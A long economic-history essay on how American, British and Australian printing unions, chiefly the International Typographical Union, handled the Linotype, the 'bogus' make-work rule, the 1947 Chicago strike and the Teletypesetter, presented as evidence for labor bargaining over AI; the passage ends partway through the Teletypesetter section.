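# How printing unions shaped the pace of automation, and what that suggests for AI

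## How typesetters came to control the composing room

Printing unions represent the people who set type, run presses and handle the printed output. From the 1880s to the 1980s, the unions of typesetters and press workers in the United States, Britain and Germany faced a series of machines that could do their members' work with fewer people. They welcomed some of these machines, hindered others and, late in the period, accepted several in exchange for concessions. Unions in other trades have been bargaining over artificial intelligence since 2023, and the printers' experience is evidence of what such bargaining can achieve.

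A union can try to influence the *pace* of a new machine's spread, meaning how soon and how fast employers adopt it. It can also try to influence the *terms*, meaning who operates the machine, at what pay, and what happens to the people it displaces. A union may win good terms without slowing the machine's spread, or delay the machine for years and leave its members no better off when it arrives.

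Most of the cases come from newspapers, and most concern compositors, the workers who set type. American newspapers usually called them printers, although other people ran the presses. They worked in the composing room, which turned text into type and assembled the type into pages. Their union in the United States and Canada was the International Typographical Union (ITU), founded in 1852 by delegates from 14 cities.

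### How a newspaper was made

Before 1890 compositors set type much as their predecessors had in the sixteenth century. *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (Kjaer 1929), written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes the steps. The compositor picked pieces of metal type one at a time from a case with a compartment for each character and lined them up in a composing stick, a small tray. Spaces between the words filled out each line to the exact width of the column. When the stick was full, at about 13 lines, the compositor emptied it into a galley, a longer tray that held roughly a column. A proofreader checked an inked impression against the original text, and compositors corrected the metal. Make-up men then arranged the columns into pages and wedged each page into a metal frame for the pressroom. After the print run, compositors returned each piece of type to its compartment,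 a job they called distribution.

Publishers paid typesetters by the thousand ems, an em being a square as wide and as high as the type size. An average typesetter set no more than 1,000 ems an hour by hand, or about 1,500 letters. By Kjaer's figures, the composing room of a hand shop in 1896 needed about 385 man-hours to produce four pages, while a large pressroom could print 10,000 copies of a four-page section with about an hour and a half of labor, not counting time to prepare the presses. Composition cost the same for 10,000 copies as for a million, so it weighed most heavily on small papers.

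By the 1950s machines set nearly all the ordinary text, but the order of work had changed little. Linotype operators cast news stories in lines of metal type, while other compositors set headlines and advertisements, partly by hand. Proofreaders and make-up men then did their work as before. Photoengravers made the plates for pictures. Stereotypers pressed a papier-mâché sheet against each finished page to make a mold, then cast a curved metal plate from it. As the printing-history site CircuitousRoot explains, type is flat and a fast rotary press needs a curved surface, so the speed of the pressroom depended on this step. Pressmen printed the paper, mailers bundled it, and drivers took it to trains and newsstands.

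Several of these crafts had once belonged to the ITU and left around 1900 to form their own unions. The printers kept typesetting, and at most major papers they were roughly as numerous as all the other production crafts together, according to APWU's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), a history in the postal union's magazine. *Printing the World's Greatest Newspaper* lists a regular force of 280 in the Chicago Tribune's composing room in 1938, including 85 Linotype operators, 81 hand compositors and 31 make-up men. Even a local paper of the 1940s might set 100,000 words a day, according to Times Hudson Valley's *Composing room next stop in imaginary tour of News*.

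In March 1950, production workers at newspapers averaged $2.12 an hour, compared with $1.43 in all manufacturing. In *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953), the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the industry's high pay partly to its many skilled workers and the strong influence of the unions.

### Where the typesetters' power came from

Composition took years to learn. Kjaer thought it demanded "special knowledge of practically all educational subjects" as well as quick hands, and by the early 1900s the union wanted four years of apprenticeship before anyone operated a Linotype. But a skill is scarce only if few people learn it, and at first the printers struggled to limit the number of learners. Delegates to their first national convention, in 1850, complained that there were too many printers. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, the labor economist Barnett (1926) judged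 that local unions had only very partial success in limiting apprentices, because a boy who could set plain text soon earned the publisher more than he cost. Surplus men drifted from town to town as "tramp" printers. The Linotype eased the problem, because once machines set the plain text, publishers had less to gain from taking on boys, and the number of apprentices came closer to what the trade needed.

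Control of hiring mattered as much as control of training. *Trade unionism in the United States* explains that unions wanted both apprenticeship rules and the closed shop, in which an employer may hire only union members, because a union that supplies all the qualified workers can set conditions that no single worker could. *Recalling the ITU* (Kerth, 2024) describes how hiring worked in the 1960s. A printer looking for a day's work put a slip with their name on a board in the composing room, and the union's representative hired from the top of the board, without interviews or application forms. A publisher filling a permanent job had to offer it first to the printer at the top. A member with a traveling card could look for work the same way in another city the next day.

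That representative was the chairman of the chapel, which was the union body in each shop and went by the same name in Britain. Members elected the chairman from the floor. By Kerth's account, a foreman could not give a printer orders directly and had to take any complaint to the chairman. She writes as a devoted member who worked mostly on big-city papers, and chapels in weaker union towns presumably had less authority. The chapel also policed jurisdiction, the union's recognized right to reserve certain work for its members. Helen Zalph, a printer at the New York Daily News, recalled in a 1981 interview (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*) that her colleagues chased anyone who was not a printer off the floor just for touching a piece of hot metal.

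Union law backed the chapels. Until the 1880s the ITU's locals were almost independent, but from about 1888 the national body began to take power from them. Barnett thought the need for a common policy on typesetting machines sped this up. National conventions passed general laws that bound every local, so a publisher who disliked a rule would meet the same rule in other union cities. No local could lawfully strike without the consent of the national executive board, so the national officers could restrain a local that wanted to fight a machine by refusing to back it.

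The product gave the printers their remaining advantage. Publishers couldn't stockpile newspapers before a strike, as a steelmaker can stockpile steel, because a paper is worth almost nothing a day late. They also lost the advertising revenue from any issue they missed. Kjaer found that daily papers constantly accepted higher labor costs for the sake of speed, and overtime customarily paid one and a half times the regular hourly rate. In the hand-setting era, publishers liked to keep more compositors than they needed for most of the day because the last hours before the presses started were so busy. Newspapers were also unusually vulnerable to boycotts, and Barnett thought that fear of one probably helped the union in some offices.

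This control had a gap, because publishers could buy type that someone else had set. Before the Linotype, many papers cut costs with "plate matter", columns that an outside supplier had already cast in metal, and local unions argued with publishers over it for years. The union also tried to close this gap with its "bogus" rule, under which members set such material again and threw the result away.

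### Three waves of machines

The Linotype came first. Its operator sat at a keyboard that released small brass molds, one for each letter. When a line was full, the machine spaced it out, cast it as a single bar of metal and returned the molds to their places while the operator keyed the next line. After printing, workers melted the bars down, so nobody had to sort used type back into its cases. The New York Tribune cast the first line in a newspaper office on July 3, 1886, and the improved model of 1890 made the machine a commercial success.

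Barnett estimated that one machine operator did the work of four hand compositors. Kjaer's figures for 1896 suggest six, with four pages taking 350 man-hours to set by hand and 57 by machine. Most of the difference probably comes from which shops Kjaer sampled. Four of the five hand shops set only about 560 to 670 ems an hour, while the machine figures came largely from faster, better-equipped papers. The fifth hand shop reached 1,000 ems, which gives a ratio close to Barnett's. The composing room as a whole saved less labor, because people still had to read proofs, set advertisements and make up pages. In total, four pages took a hand shop 385 man-hours in 1896 and a representative machine shop 204 in 1916.

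The Teletypesetter separated the keyboard from the casting machine. A typist punched the text into paper tape, which then drove a Linotype. The system dates from the late 1920s, but newspapers adopted it widely only in the early 1950s, when the news agencies began sending tape by wire. It saved a moderate amount of labor on text that a paper keyed itself. Linotypes had a standard speed of six and a half lines a minute, or nearly 10,000 ems an hour in small news type, while operators in the 1890s averaged about 4,000. Tape might at best have raised a machine's output about two and a half times, and somebody still had to punch it. It saved far more labor on agency news, because one typist could do the keying for hundreds of papers. The new keyboard was also easier to learn. In 1962 the Oakland Tribune hired Kerth, a former office typist, and trained her in a couple of months.

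Cold type replaced metal type with text on paper or film, produced by photographic and later computer-driven machines, which printers cut into strips and pasted onto pages. The Library of Congress (2022) dates the term to the 1960s, when early computers entered printing and people needed a contrast with the "hot type" of the Linotype. The Washington Post printed its last page of Linotype metal in October 1980. Zalph, a printer, estimated in 1981 that the Daily News composing room had half its former printers and was doing almost double the work, which would make each printer about four times as productive. Her estimate was an impression, not a measurement, but she added that the room could have done much more if there had been demand. She also said that printers no longer needed to know typefaces or type sizes because the computer handled both.

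### Accepting a machine, obstructing it or selling consent

Printing unions had three main ways to influence how publishers introduced machines: work rules, job guarantees and strikes. Work rules govern how members do the job, including how many people staff a machine and who may touch it. A rule that requires extra workers reduces the savings, so the publisher has less reason to buy the machine, while a rule that only reserves the keyboard for members changes who gains. A job guarantee is an employer's promise not to lay off named employees because of new technology. It delays part of the savings until those employees retire or leave, but it can also speed adoption by removing their reason to resist. A strike can cause losses that outweigh years of savings from a machine, or persuade the employer to share those savings. The losses are smaller if the employer can keep operating without the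 strikers, which some new machines made easier.

Barnett compared printers with stonecutters and glass-bottle workers to explain why some unions accept machines and others obstruct them. Most union leaders believed resistance was futile. Members often disagreed, because when a machine first appears nobody knows who will lose their job, so everyone has a reason to want it stopped. Obstruction was therefore more likely where local unions made the decisions, although one highly centralized glass union tried it too. Acceptance was easier where the machine still needed the old skill, saved a moderate amount of labor and made the product cheap enough to increase demand. The Linotype met all three conditions. Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, recalled urging the ITU's president not to oppose it and to make sure workers controlled its use through their union.

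In June 1899, Chicago's stonecutters stopped every stone-planing machine in the city, and the machines stood idle until after a building strike the following year. Barnett had no doubt that such opposition had slowed the planer's adoption. But employers moved work to non-union plants or hired non-union men, and the stonecutters' union did not use the time it gained to find its members other work. By 1915, about half of the country's stonecutters had probably lost their place in the trade. Barnett allowed that obstruction might succeed, at least for long enough to let the number of handworkers shrink, where the machine saved little and the union fully controlled the workers around it.

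Barnett listed five policies open to a union: opposing the machine, cutting hand workers' wages to compete with it, claiming the job of operating it, limiting entry to the trade, and sharing out the remaining work. He did not list agreeing to automation in exchange for concessions, which became the central policy of American printers in the 1970s, when some of them let publishers automate as they wished in return for lifetime job guarantees.

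A union can sell its consent to a machine when it can still delay the machine but no longer expects to keep the work. Suppose a machine would save a publisher $1 million a year and the union could delay it for three years. The publisher would gain by paying anything up to about $3 million for consent now, and current members would gain by accepting if they expected to lose the work in the fourth year anyway. The price depends on how long the union can still cause delay, so a union that waits until the publisher can print without its members has little left to sell. Current members vote on the deal, but many of the jobs it gives up would have gone to people who had not yet entered the trade.

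## The Linotype, 1887-1904: accepting the machine and claiming the work

The Linotype spread through American newspapers in roughly ten years, and the ITU made almost no attempt to stop it. Production stayed below 70 machines a year up to 1891, then rose to 288 in 1892 and 1,076 in 1895, the busiest year of the period. By January 1904 about 7,500 were running in the United States and Canada. Barnett got these figures from the manufacturer and took the rest of his account largely from the union's convention records and counts, so he is more reliable on the union's decisions than on shops where it had no members.

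### Claiming the keyboard

In June 1888, when fewer than 100 machines were running and most of those were on trial, the union's convention in Kansas City voted to recognize typesetting machines. It told locals to push for union men to run them at the same pay as hand compositors. The 1889 convention made this a general law, requiring that "practical printers" run the machines in every union office and that each local set a wage scale for machine work. Printers were slow to learn the machine, and the 1890 convention urged them to do so.

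In February 1891 the Indianapolis local sent two members to New York to see the machines at work. They reported that operators on the improved model averaged 3,000 ems an hour and might reach 4,000. They recommended paying operators by time and giving them a shorter day than hand compositors worked. Compositors had always been paid by the piece, but nobody yet knew how much a Linotype operator could produce, so there was no basis for a fair piece rate. That June the convention adopted both recommendations and set a maximum day of eight hours, reasoning that machine work was more exhausting. Supporters of local autonomy got both rules repealed in 1893, but most locals wrote them into their agreements anyway.

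The 1889 law kept both outsiders and apprentices off the machines. This broke with custom, since the union had always treated any work in a printing office as fit for an apprentice. Members wanted displaced hand compositors to have the first chance to learn, and they knew that boys would learn faster. They also feared that machine work might pass to people who were not printers. In 1893 the convention let apprentices onto the machines in their final year, at two-thirds pay. A year later, with hand compositors losing work quickly, it withdrew the concession and admitted only indentured apprentices, who were very few, for their last six weeks at full pay. From 1899 other apprentices could practise during their last three months, but the employer could not use anything they set. The union dropped the ban on using their work in 1903.

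Reserving the keyboard for printers would have achieved little if they could not use it. Locals therefore negotiated "learners' scales" with employers, under which a compositor accepted lower wages for a limited period while learning. This gave publishers less reason to replace local men with experts from other cities. In 1894 the union's convention went further and gave an office's existing staff first claim on its machines, with room for one outside expert. After a traveling operator appealed against the San Francisco local, the union's president, William Prescott, struck the rule down because the union's constitution entitled a member with a traveling card to the help of any local. Most locals then got the same result by agreement with individual employers. Several of the larger locals bought or rented machines for members to practise on.

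All this probably made the Linotype spread faster. Publishers wanted it badly. Whitelaw Reid, editor of the New York Tribune, had financed its inventor, Ottmar Mergenthaler, according to the Skyscraper Museum. But publishers lacked people who could run the machine, and Barnett thought the locals' efforts to supply operators had "much facilitated" its introduction.

The ITU rejected two of the five policies on Barnett's list: opposing the machine and cutting hand wages to compete with it. A few small locals refused for a time to set a wage scale for machines, until the national officers persuaded them. In Kansas, printers used political influence to keep the Linotype out of the state printing office for a while. Prescott told the 1894 convention that hand compositors would have to accept wage cuts of 40 to 60 percent to match the machine, and that they could live better than that in almost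 any unskilled job. Some displaced men tried to compete anyway, forming partnerships that sold ready-set type to publishers. They charged no more than publishers used to pay their own compositors, and had to cover rent, light and type out of that price. The locals mostly tolerated these partnerships.

Besides claiming the machine and limiting entry, the union had to share out the remaining work, because the machine's busiest years coincided with a depression. The separate union of German-language printers had a fifth of its members out of work in October 1893. The ITU kept no such count, but Barnett thought its share was smaller, though still very great. The ITU paid no unemployment benefit and relied on an old custom by which members with regular jobs gave up some of their days to substitutes. Local unions in several cities now limited members to five days a week so that more substitutes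 could work.

Sharing helped for a few years, but displaced men crowded into the remaining hand offices just as those offices were disappearing. The men permanently displaced were mainly older compositors who had specialized in plain text and could not work the machine fast enough. Some moved to small towns that still set type by hand, and others left printing. Barnett doubted that a benefit fund would have helped them, since they had to leave the trade anyway and might as well do it early.

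### How many jobs the machine took

Barnett estimated how many hand compositors it would have taken to set the type that Linotypes were setting in January 1904. He started with 7,500 machines, each doing the work of four hand compositors, which gives 30,000. Many machines ran for two or three shifts, so there were about one and a half operators to each machine, which raises the figure to 45,000. Operators worked about eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked about ten, so he took off a fifth:

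7,500 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 36,000

Barnett called this the potential displacement, and it greatly overstates the jobs lost. The machines needed about 11,000 operators, nearly all of them printers, so at most about 25,000 people could have lost work. Even that figure is too high, because publishers would not have paid for the same amount of type at the old price.

Kjaer's slower hand shops suggest that the ratio of four to one may be too low. The Alexander Lawson Archive's *December 13* reproduces an 1873 item in which a newspaper in Troy, New York, boasted that a compositor had averaged 10,366 ems per ten-hour day for a year. If that was worth boasting about, ordinary compositors set less than the 1,000 ems an hour that Barnett allowed them.

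A count from New York gives a better measure of the jobs lost. In 1895 William Ferguson, the secretary of Big Six, reported to the state's labor commissioner on 15 offices that had installed 293 Linotypes. They had employed 1,512 printers before the machines and 968 afterwards, a fall of 36 percent, or just under two printers per machine. Barnett attributed the difference from his four-to-one ratio mainly to the practice of putting hand compositors in charge of the machines. The operators were also still slow, at 3,445 ems an hour, and cheaper typesetting had already led publishers to set somewhat more type.

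The first two reasons seem to account for nearly all of it. Barnett put the number of operators in these offices at 300 to 400. At that speed, working eight-hour days, they would have done the work of roughly 830 to 1,100 hand compositors working ten-hour days. After subtracting the operators, that leaves a surplus of 530 to 700 people. The offices shed 544, so growth in demand can't have saved many jobs in those first years. The true loss may have been greater, because the offices had used 396 substitutes before the machines came, and Barnett gives no figure for substitutes afterwards.

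Growth mattered much more after 1896. Publishers stopped buying ready-cast plate matter and set their own text. Editors discarded type more freely once it was cheap to set, and competing newspapers added pages. The ITU's president testified that by 1900 the newspapers that had installed machines around 1895 employed as many printers as before. This was partly luck, since, as Barnett pointed out, the extra work would have gone to the pressmen if publishers had used the savings to cut the price of existing papers and sell more copies.

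In Melbourne the compositors' unions also kept the Linotype for their own members, which decided who got the good jobs but had much less influence on how many there were. The city's two leading newspapers, The Age and The Argus, discharged more than two-thirds of their composing staff, according to the Old Treasury Building, a Melbourne museum. The jobs that remained paid very well. In 1926 operators on the Melbourne Herald averaged £12 to £14 a week, when the basic male wage was a little over £4.

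### Hours, pay and speed

The printers' clearest gain was a shorter day. Under piece rates, the unions had worried about getting enough hours rather than limiting them, and the day was rarely shorter than ten hours, including the time spent returning type to its cases. By January 1904, 68 percent of union wage scales for machine operators set a week of 48 hours or less. Larger locals tended to have shorter hours, so Barnett estimated that 80 to 90 percent of operators had such a week. The rest of the composing room moved to the same hours.

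Publishers gave this up easily, because with machines they could afford enough capacity for the rush before press time without keeping everybody there all day. Commercial printers had also seen shorter hours coming. The Alexander Lawson Archive's *October 9* records that in October 1889 Andrew McNally, president of their employers' association, told its annual meeting that firms could not find enough competent workmen even at high wages. The members already thought the eight-hour day would probably become general.

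Hourly pay rose, but daily pay hardly changed. Barnett compared the hand rates of 1891 with the operators' scales of 1904 in the ten largest American cities. He reports an increase of about 20 percent an hour, but the city rates he lists imply about 25 percent, from roughly 40 cents to 49 for day work. An operator therefore earned about as much in eight hours as a hand compositor had earned in ten. Many earned more, since employers often paid fast operators above the scale. In New York the union claimed that half the newspaper operators received more than the minimum.

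The publisher still kept most of the saving. An operator who earned 49 cents an hour and set 4,000 ems in that time cost about 12 cents per thousand, compared with 40 cents by hand. The publisher also had to pay for the machine, but even a generous wage scale made little difference to whether it was worth buying. This is probably the main reason the union could win good terms without slowing the machine's adoption.

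The ITU had no such success in limiting speed. In 1893 it barred members from working to a quota set by the employer and from accepting bonuses for extra output. Nearly all newspapers set quotas anyway, and in 1903 the union repealed the ban. By 1904 little was left of its limits on speed except a rule on bonuses and a ban on taking part in speed contests, which the union disliked because they gave employers exaggerated ideas of a normal day's work.

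### Union strength or the printer's skill

Gompers told the federal Industrial Commission that the printers had avoided a "wholesale disaster" because employers had to reckon with their union. D. F. Kennedy, an organizer in Indiana for Gompers's federation, testified that without the union, typists would be running the machines. The labor economist John R. Commons wrote in a 1906 article that the machine had made it possible to replace boys who trained for three years with girls who trained for three months, and that the union had prevented this in union offices.

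If they were right, the union was keeping expensive workers in a job that cheaper ones could do, and the arrangement should have come under growing pressure. Barnett looked for signs of that pressure and found very few. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators early on and gave up. Non-union offices, which could hire whomever they liked, nearly always hired printers, and so did offices in other countries. Union members made up 92 percent of male operators in 1901 and 94.5 percent in 1904. The union officials' counts missed more non-members than members, but that should not have affected the trend much.

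Barnett attributed this to how the machine worked and what it cost to run. A Linotype's output depended directly on its operator, who needed all of a compositor's knowledge except the layout of the type case, and had to apply it faster. Interest, maintenance, floor space and power cost nearly the same whether the machine set a lot of type or a little, so a slow operator was expensive even at low wages.

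This is more persuasive about unskilled labor than about women. In 1900 women were about 15 percent of American printers and compositors, but in 1904 they were only about 5 percent of machine operators. If only the old skill had counted, women who set type by hand should have moved to the keyboard in roughly their old proportion. They may have worked mostly in small shops that had no machines, a possibility Barnett did not examine. But the unions had also closed the usual way into the trade to women. Ada Wolff, a Linotype operator at the New York Times who appears in the Gotham Center's *Working Against Type*, could not get a union apprenticeship because she was a girl, and learned the trade from the age of eleven in her uncle's print shop. Pelletier (2026), in *neither boy nor man*, found from printers' journals of the time that hand typesetters in Canada, where the ITU also organized, saw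 women, apprentices and Black, Indigenous and Chinese compositors as threats to the trade alongside the machine itself.

The behavior of non-union offices is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the time smaller papers bought machines, the big union newspapers had trained the experienced operators, and the union had kept apprentices and outsiders out of that training. Barnett counted this ready supply of operators among the union's advantages, along with publishers' fear of a boycott. Skill probably made printers the natural choice to run the machine. The union's rules then determined which printers got the work and helped to set their hours and pay. Gompers's account would be a poor guide for a union whose members' skill was not needed to run the new machine.

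### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

The stone-planer, which cut building stone to a flat or molded surface, did the work of seven or eight men using hammers and chisels. Chicago stonecutters struck in 1896 to limit planers to eight hours a day, and the contractors responded by buying more planers. In 1898 the stonecutters demanded four hand cutters for every planer and settled for two. In June 1899 they banned the planers, which put more than $100,000 worth of machinery out of use. During the building strike of 1900 the contractors set up a rival union and made an agreement with it that ruled out any restriction on machinery.

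The national union meanwhile tried to stop planed stone from entering cities without planers. Its branches near the quarries would not enforce the rule because their members made their living cutting stone for other places. After years of quarrels, the union repealed the rule in 1908 by a branch vote of 957 to 521. By then contractors in several cities were dealing with rival unions, and in 1913 the national union regained the members it had lost to them by giving up nearly all its claims over machinery. It had not claimed the planer jobs until 1902, when unskilled men already held them.

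Most stonecutters would have lost their trade even if they had not resisted the planer. Barnett estimated that there was only about one planer operator for every ten stonecutters in 1915, so winning all of those jobs would have saved few people. Cheaper stone did not bring in more work either. Limestone that sold in Chicago for $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s sold for about $1.12 in 1913, but builders still turned to concrete and terra cotta. The stonecutters' resistance did lose them control of the trade. Still, their wages held up surprisingly well, rising only a little more slowly than those of granite cutters, because other building unions backed them.

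Glassmaking offers a better test of union policy, because two unions faced the same machine. In the early 1890s a semi-automatic machine that pressed and blew jars came into use. The Flint Glass Workers insisted on limiting its output to what a hand blower made, so that it would save nothing on labor. The manufacturer who owned the patent stopped using the machine for small jars in his own union factory and licensed it to other manufacturers, all of them non-union. From 1898 the Glass Bottle Blowers instead promised not to interfere with the machine and asked that their members have preference in running it. By 1905 they had largely won that work from the Flints. The two unions together had about two-thirds of the country's bottle blowers in 1896, and in 1907 the Glass Bottle Blowers alone had 88 percent of the trade's skilled workers.

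The Blowers then faced the Owens machine, in use from about 1905, which sucked glass from the furnace and made the bottle without help. Its maker put the labor cost of a gross of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand. The machine's attendants earned 20 cents an hour when blowers earned around seven dollars a day, and the union did not ask for the jobs. Instead, the union tried Barnett's other remedies. It reduced the number of apprentices, pressed for three shifts a day to spread the work, and from 1909 accepted cuts in hand rates of 10 to 20 percent at a time. Barnett found that the wage cuts had no appreciable effect on how much work the machine took. The number of skilled blowers and machine operators in union factories fell from about 9,600 in 1907 to about 4,000 in 1917.

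The company that owned the Owens machine slowed its spread by licensing it only to selected manufacturers, each for particular kinds of bottle. It preferred a good profit on part of the market to a price war over all of it.

### When a union could have held a machine back

Barnett used these cases to ask what decides how much skill a machine displaces. He counted a blower's skill as displaced if the man left the trade, but also if he ended up watching a machine at a laborer's wage. He named five factors: how fast the machine comes in, how easily workers can move to other parts of the trade, how far lower prices increase demand, how much labor the machine saves, and how much of the old skill it still needs. The last three differed sharply between the machines, as his comparison below shows.

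| Machine | Handworkers equal to one operator | Need for the old skill | Did lower cost increase the trade's work? | Outcome for skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Nearly all of it | Yes, strongly after 1896 | Some older men lost their trade; total employment grew |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Part of it | Little, but demand for bottles grew anyway | Few left the trade |
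| Stone-planer | 8 | Part of it | No | About half left the trade |
| Owens bottle machine | 18 | None | Little, but demand for bottles grew anyway | More than half lost skilled work by 1917 |

Barnett concluded that union policy explained very little of the difference in the last column. Unions had done much better at protecting the wages of the handworkers who remained. He studied only four machines in three industries, all with old and powerful unions, so he could not show what happened in trades without a union. But the experience of the glass unions supports his conclusion. Whether they resisted or accepted the semi-automatic machine affected who controlled the work, but the machine displaced few blowers either way.

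Introducing a machine slowly gives workers time to retire or move before it reaches them, but Barnett pointed out that this reduces the total loss only if the trade stops taking in new people. Otherwise the older workers keep their jobs for longer, the newcomers lose theirs, and the total loss is the same. This happened to the bottle blowers, who still accepted apprentices in most years while their trade was shrinking. Barnett thought that reforming their apprenticeship rules earlier would have kept a thousand or more people out of a dying craft. A union that delays a machine therefore gains little for its trade unless it also stops admitting new people.

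Barnett's conditions for successful opposition were that the machine saved little and that the union fully controlled the surrounding workers. Few unions could meet them. The nearest case he described was St. Louis, where stonecutters kept planers out from 1900 until 1915 because a strong council of building unions made it very hard for contractors to use machine-cut stone. Even with the best-organized composing rooms in the country, the ITU could hardly have done the same with the Linotype, which cut the labor cost of setting plain text by more than two-thirds.

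## Paid to set type that was thrown away: make-work rules and the Teletypesetter

The ITU's 1889 law reserved the Linotype keyboard for its members, but a publisher could still print from type that compositors elsewhere had set, most often for advertisements. After one newspaper's compositors set an advertisement, workers pressed cardboard against the type to make a mold called a matrix, or "mat". Other papers got copies of the mat at little or no cost, cast metal from them, and printed the same advertisement without paying a compositor to set it.

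Under the "bogus" rule, their compositors set it anyway. The paper printed the advertisement from the casting and kept a copy "on the hook" in the composing room until work was slack. A printer then set it in type at regular pay, a proofreader checked it and a printer corrected the mistakes. The finished type went into the "hell box", the bin for scrap metal, and workers melted it down to feed the typesetting machines. Very occasionally the paper used the new version when the advertisement ran again.

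The fullest description of the practice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court, in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953). The justices traced it to 1872, when printers earned piece rates and lost income at once if a publisher used outside type. Mats became a serious threat with the Linotype, and the union got publishers to agree to the resetting of local advertisements. Some publishers who set their own advertisements were glad to see rivals bear a similar cost. By 1947 the ITU had written detailed rules on bogus into its general laws, which made them a standard part of every local's contract. Locals could still negotiate time limits and exempt some advertisements, including national ones.

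### What bogus cost and what it protected

Bogus usually took 2 to 5 percent of printers' time. An official who heard evidence for the federal National Labor Relations Board found that it cost the Rochester Democrat & Chronicle over $5,000 a year, the Chicago Herald-American about $50,000 and the New York Times about $150,000. At the $99 a week that New York printers were negotiating for in the late 1940s, the Times was spending the yearly pay of about 29 printers. By 1962, resetting all outside type, including stock-market tables, cost New York's publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

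Small papers often ignored the rule. Bogus there "rarely gets set", according to MaCurdy and Pencavel's *Testing Between Competing Models of Wage and Employment Determination in Unionized Markets* (1984). The copy stayed on the hook for one, three or six months, depending on the local, and printers then often destroyed it unset. Sometimes the union offered to destroy the backlog in exchange for a wage increase of a few cents.

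While a backlog of bogus existed, a paper could not reduce its composing-room staff or turn away suitable extra printers who applied for work. The backlog was therefore useful to the union even if nobody set the type, because it guaranteed a minimum level of employment. Printers took the backlog seriously. Time magazine reported that 30 printers on the New York Herald Tribune's 2 a.m. shift once defied their foreman and left their work to inspect it. The paper fired them, and the union got them reinstated later the same day.

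According to Time, the union defended bogus as the only way to assure jobs for all its members. The union could also argue that bogus interfered little with the day's real work, because printers set it during slack periods. The publishers answered that they were paying for work that added nothing to the paper and had agreed to it only under pressure.

The rule probably did little to slow the use of mats. A mat cost almost nothing and put the advertisement in the paper sooner, so a publisher gained by using it even if a printer set the same advertisement a week later. The rule gave printers some of the savings but wasted their time.

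### Why the ban on featherbedding did not reach it

In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, over President Truman's veto. One clause, aimed at featherbedding (making an employer pay for unneeded labor), barred unions from exacting pay for services "which are not performed or not to be performed". That November the American Newspaper Publishers Association, whose members accounted for over 90 percent of newspaper circulation, brought a complaint against bogus. The labor board rejected the complaint. An appeals court upheld the board's decision, as did the Supreme Court in March 1953, with three justices dissenting.

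Justice Burton, writing for the majority, called bogus wasteful but thought Congress had deliberately left it alone. The House of Representatives had passed a much broader ban on demands for more workers than an employer "reasonably required". That wording came from a 1946 broadcasting law that a federal court had declared unconstitutional, and an appeal was still pending. Senator Taft, who led the bill in the Senate, also doubted that a board or court could decide how many workers were too many in hundreds of industries. The final text banned only what he thought was easy to judge, a union taking money for people who do not work. His example was a demand for ten musicians where there was room for six, with pay for the other four. Printers who set bogus did work, so the Court left unions and publishers to bargain over whether that work deserved pay.

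Justice Clark, dissenting, pointed out that the law forbade paying printers to stay at home but allowed paying them to set unneeded type, which also used up lead and machine time, so "the more wasteful the practice the less effectual the statute is". Justice Douglas accepted that a union could legally insist on two men for one man's job, or on musicians a theater did not want, if they played for the audience. But he thought setting type that went straight to the melting pot was no service to anyone.

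The legislative history seems to favor Burton, but Clark was right that the ruling gave unions a reason to attach some task, however pointless, to any job they wanted to protect. Anyone who wants to ban make-work in general still faces Taft's difficulty, since somebody has to decide how much labor a job needs.

### Chicago prints without its printers

The Taft-Hartley Act also banned the closed shop, which threatened the printers' control of hiring. On November 24, 1947, after a five-month dispute, the printers at Chicago's six daily newspapers went on strike. They wanted higher pay and, as Papers Past's *Chicago Papers Affected* records, a contract designed to get around the new law.

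The papers kept publishing. Typists prepared the news on the VariType, an office typewriter whose output looked something like print. Other staff pasted the typed columns onto a dummy page, photographed it and made an engraved plate of the whole page, as The Dallas Craftsman (1949), a Texas labor paper, explained. New York magazines had tried typewritten text during a printers' walkout in 1919, and it worked "to a degree", according to Glog's *The Typewriter Is Not a Typesetter* (2019). Chicago's newspapers did better, solving the main problems and returning to their normal size within three weeks, Time's *The Press* reported.

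After 17 months the Chicago Tribune was paying 161 VariType operators about $10,000 a week, or about $62 each. It had once paid 460 printers about $45,000 a week, or about $98 each. But Time's *The Press* found that at most papers the savings on wages had only balanced the extra cost of engraving a plate for every page and buying the new equipment. The Tribune's circulation had also fallen from 1,010,000 to around 950,000, and nobody was sure why.

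Typewritten newspapers therefore saved little money, and a publisher whose printers were willing to work had little reason to switch. But publishers could use the process to defeat the printers' strike even if it was no cheaper, as long as readers and advertisers put up with the results until the printers gave in.

That took 22 months. In March 1949 the publishers made what they called a final offer, with a raise of $10 a week. The Chicago local approved it, according to Time, but the ITU's president, Woodruff Randolph, had the members reject it because some clauses broke the union's own laws. Six months later he told them to accept the same raise, which brought their pay to $95.50.

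The 1,500 strikers had lost $13 million in wages, or nearly $8,700 each. At $10 a week, the raise would take almost 17 years to make that up. Strike benefits covered about two-thirds of lost wages in the first year, by Time's figures, but ITU members elsewhere had to pay for them. The ban on the closed shop seems to have changed little in practice. MaCurdy and Pencavel found the ITU still running a closed shop decades later.

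While the ITU was negotiating with New York's publishers, the New York Times hired 350 typists and other extra staff at an estimated $20,000 a week and rehearsed a 48-page VariType edition, printing a few hundred copies. Randolph then demanded jurisdiction over VariType operators. Pay was nearly settled by then. The new demand was about strikes, because papers whose typists belonged to the ITU could not publish during a printers' walkout. The publishers refused, and their national association voted $280,000 for research on new printing processes.

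### Tape from the news agencies

The Teletypesetter did to news what the mat had done to advertising, because agency tape arrived with the text already keyed.

The ITU claimed the tape as it had claimed the Linotype keyboard, arguing that punching it was composing-room work and belonged to members. This was workable where a paper punched its own tape, and the union could take in the people who did it. But the claim was weaker than the Linotype claim had been in 1889. A former typist like Kerth could learn the new keyboard in a couple of months, so the work stayed in the union mainly because of the contract.

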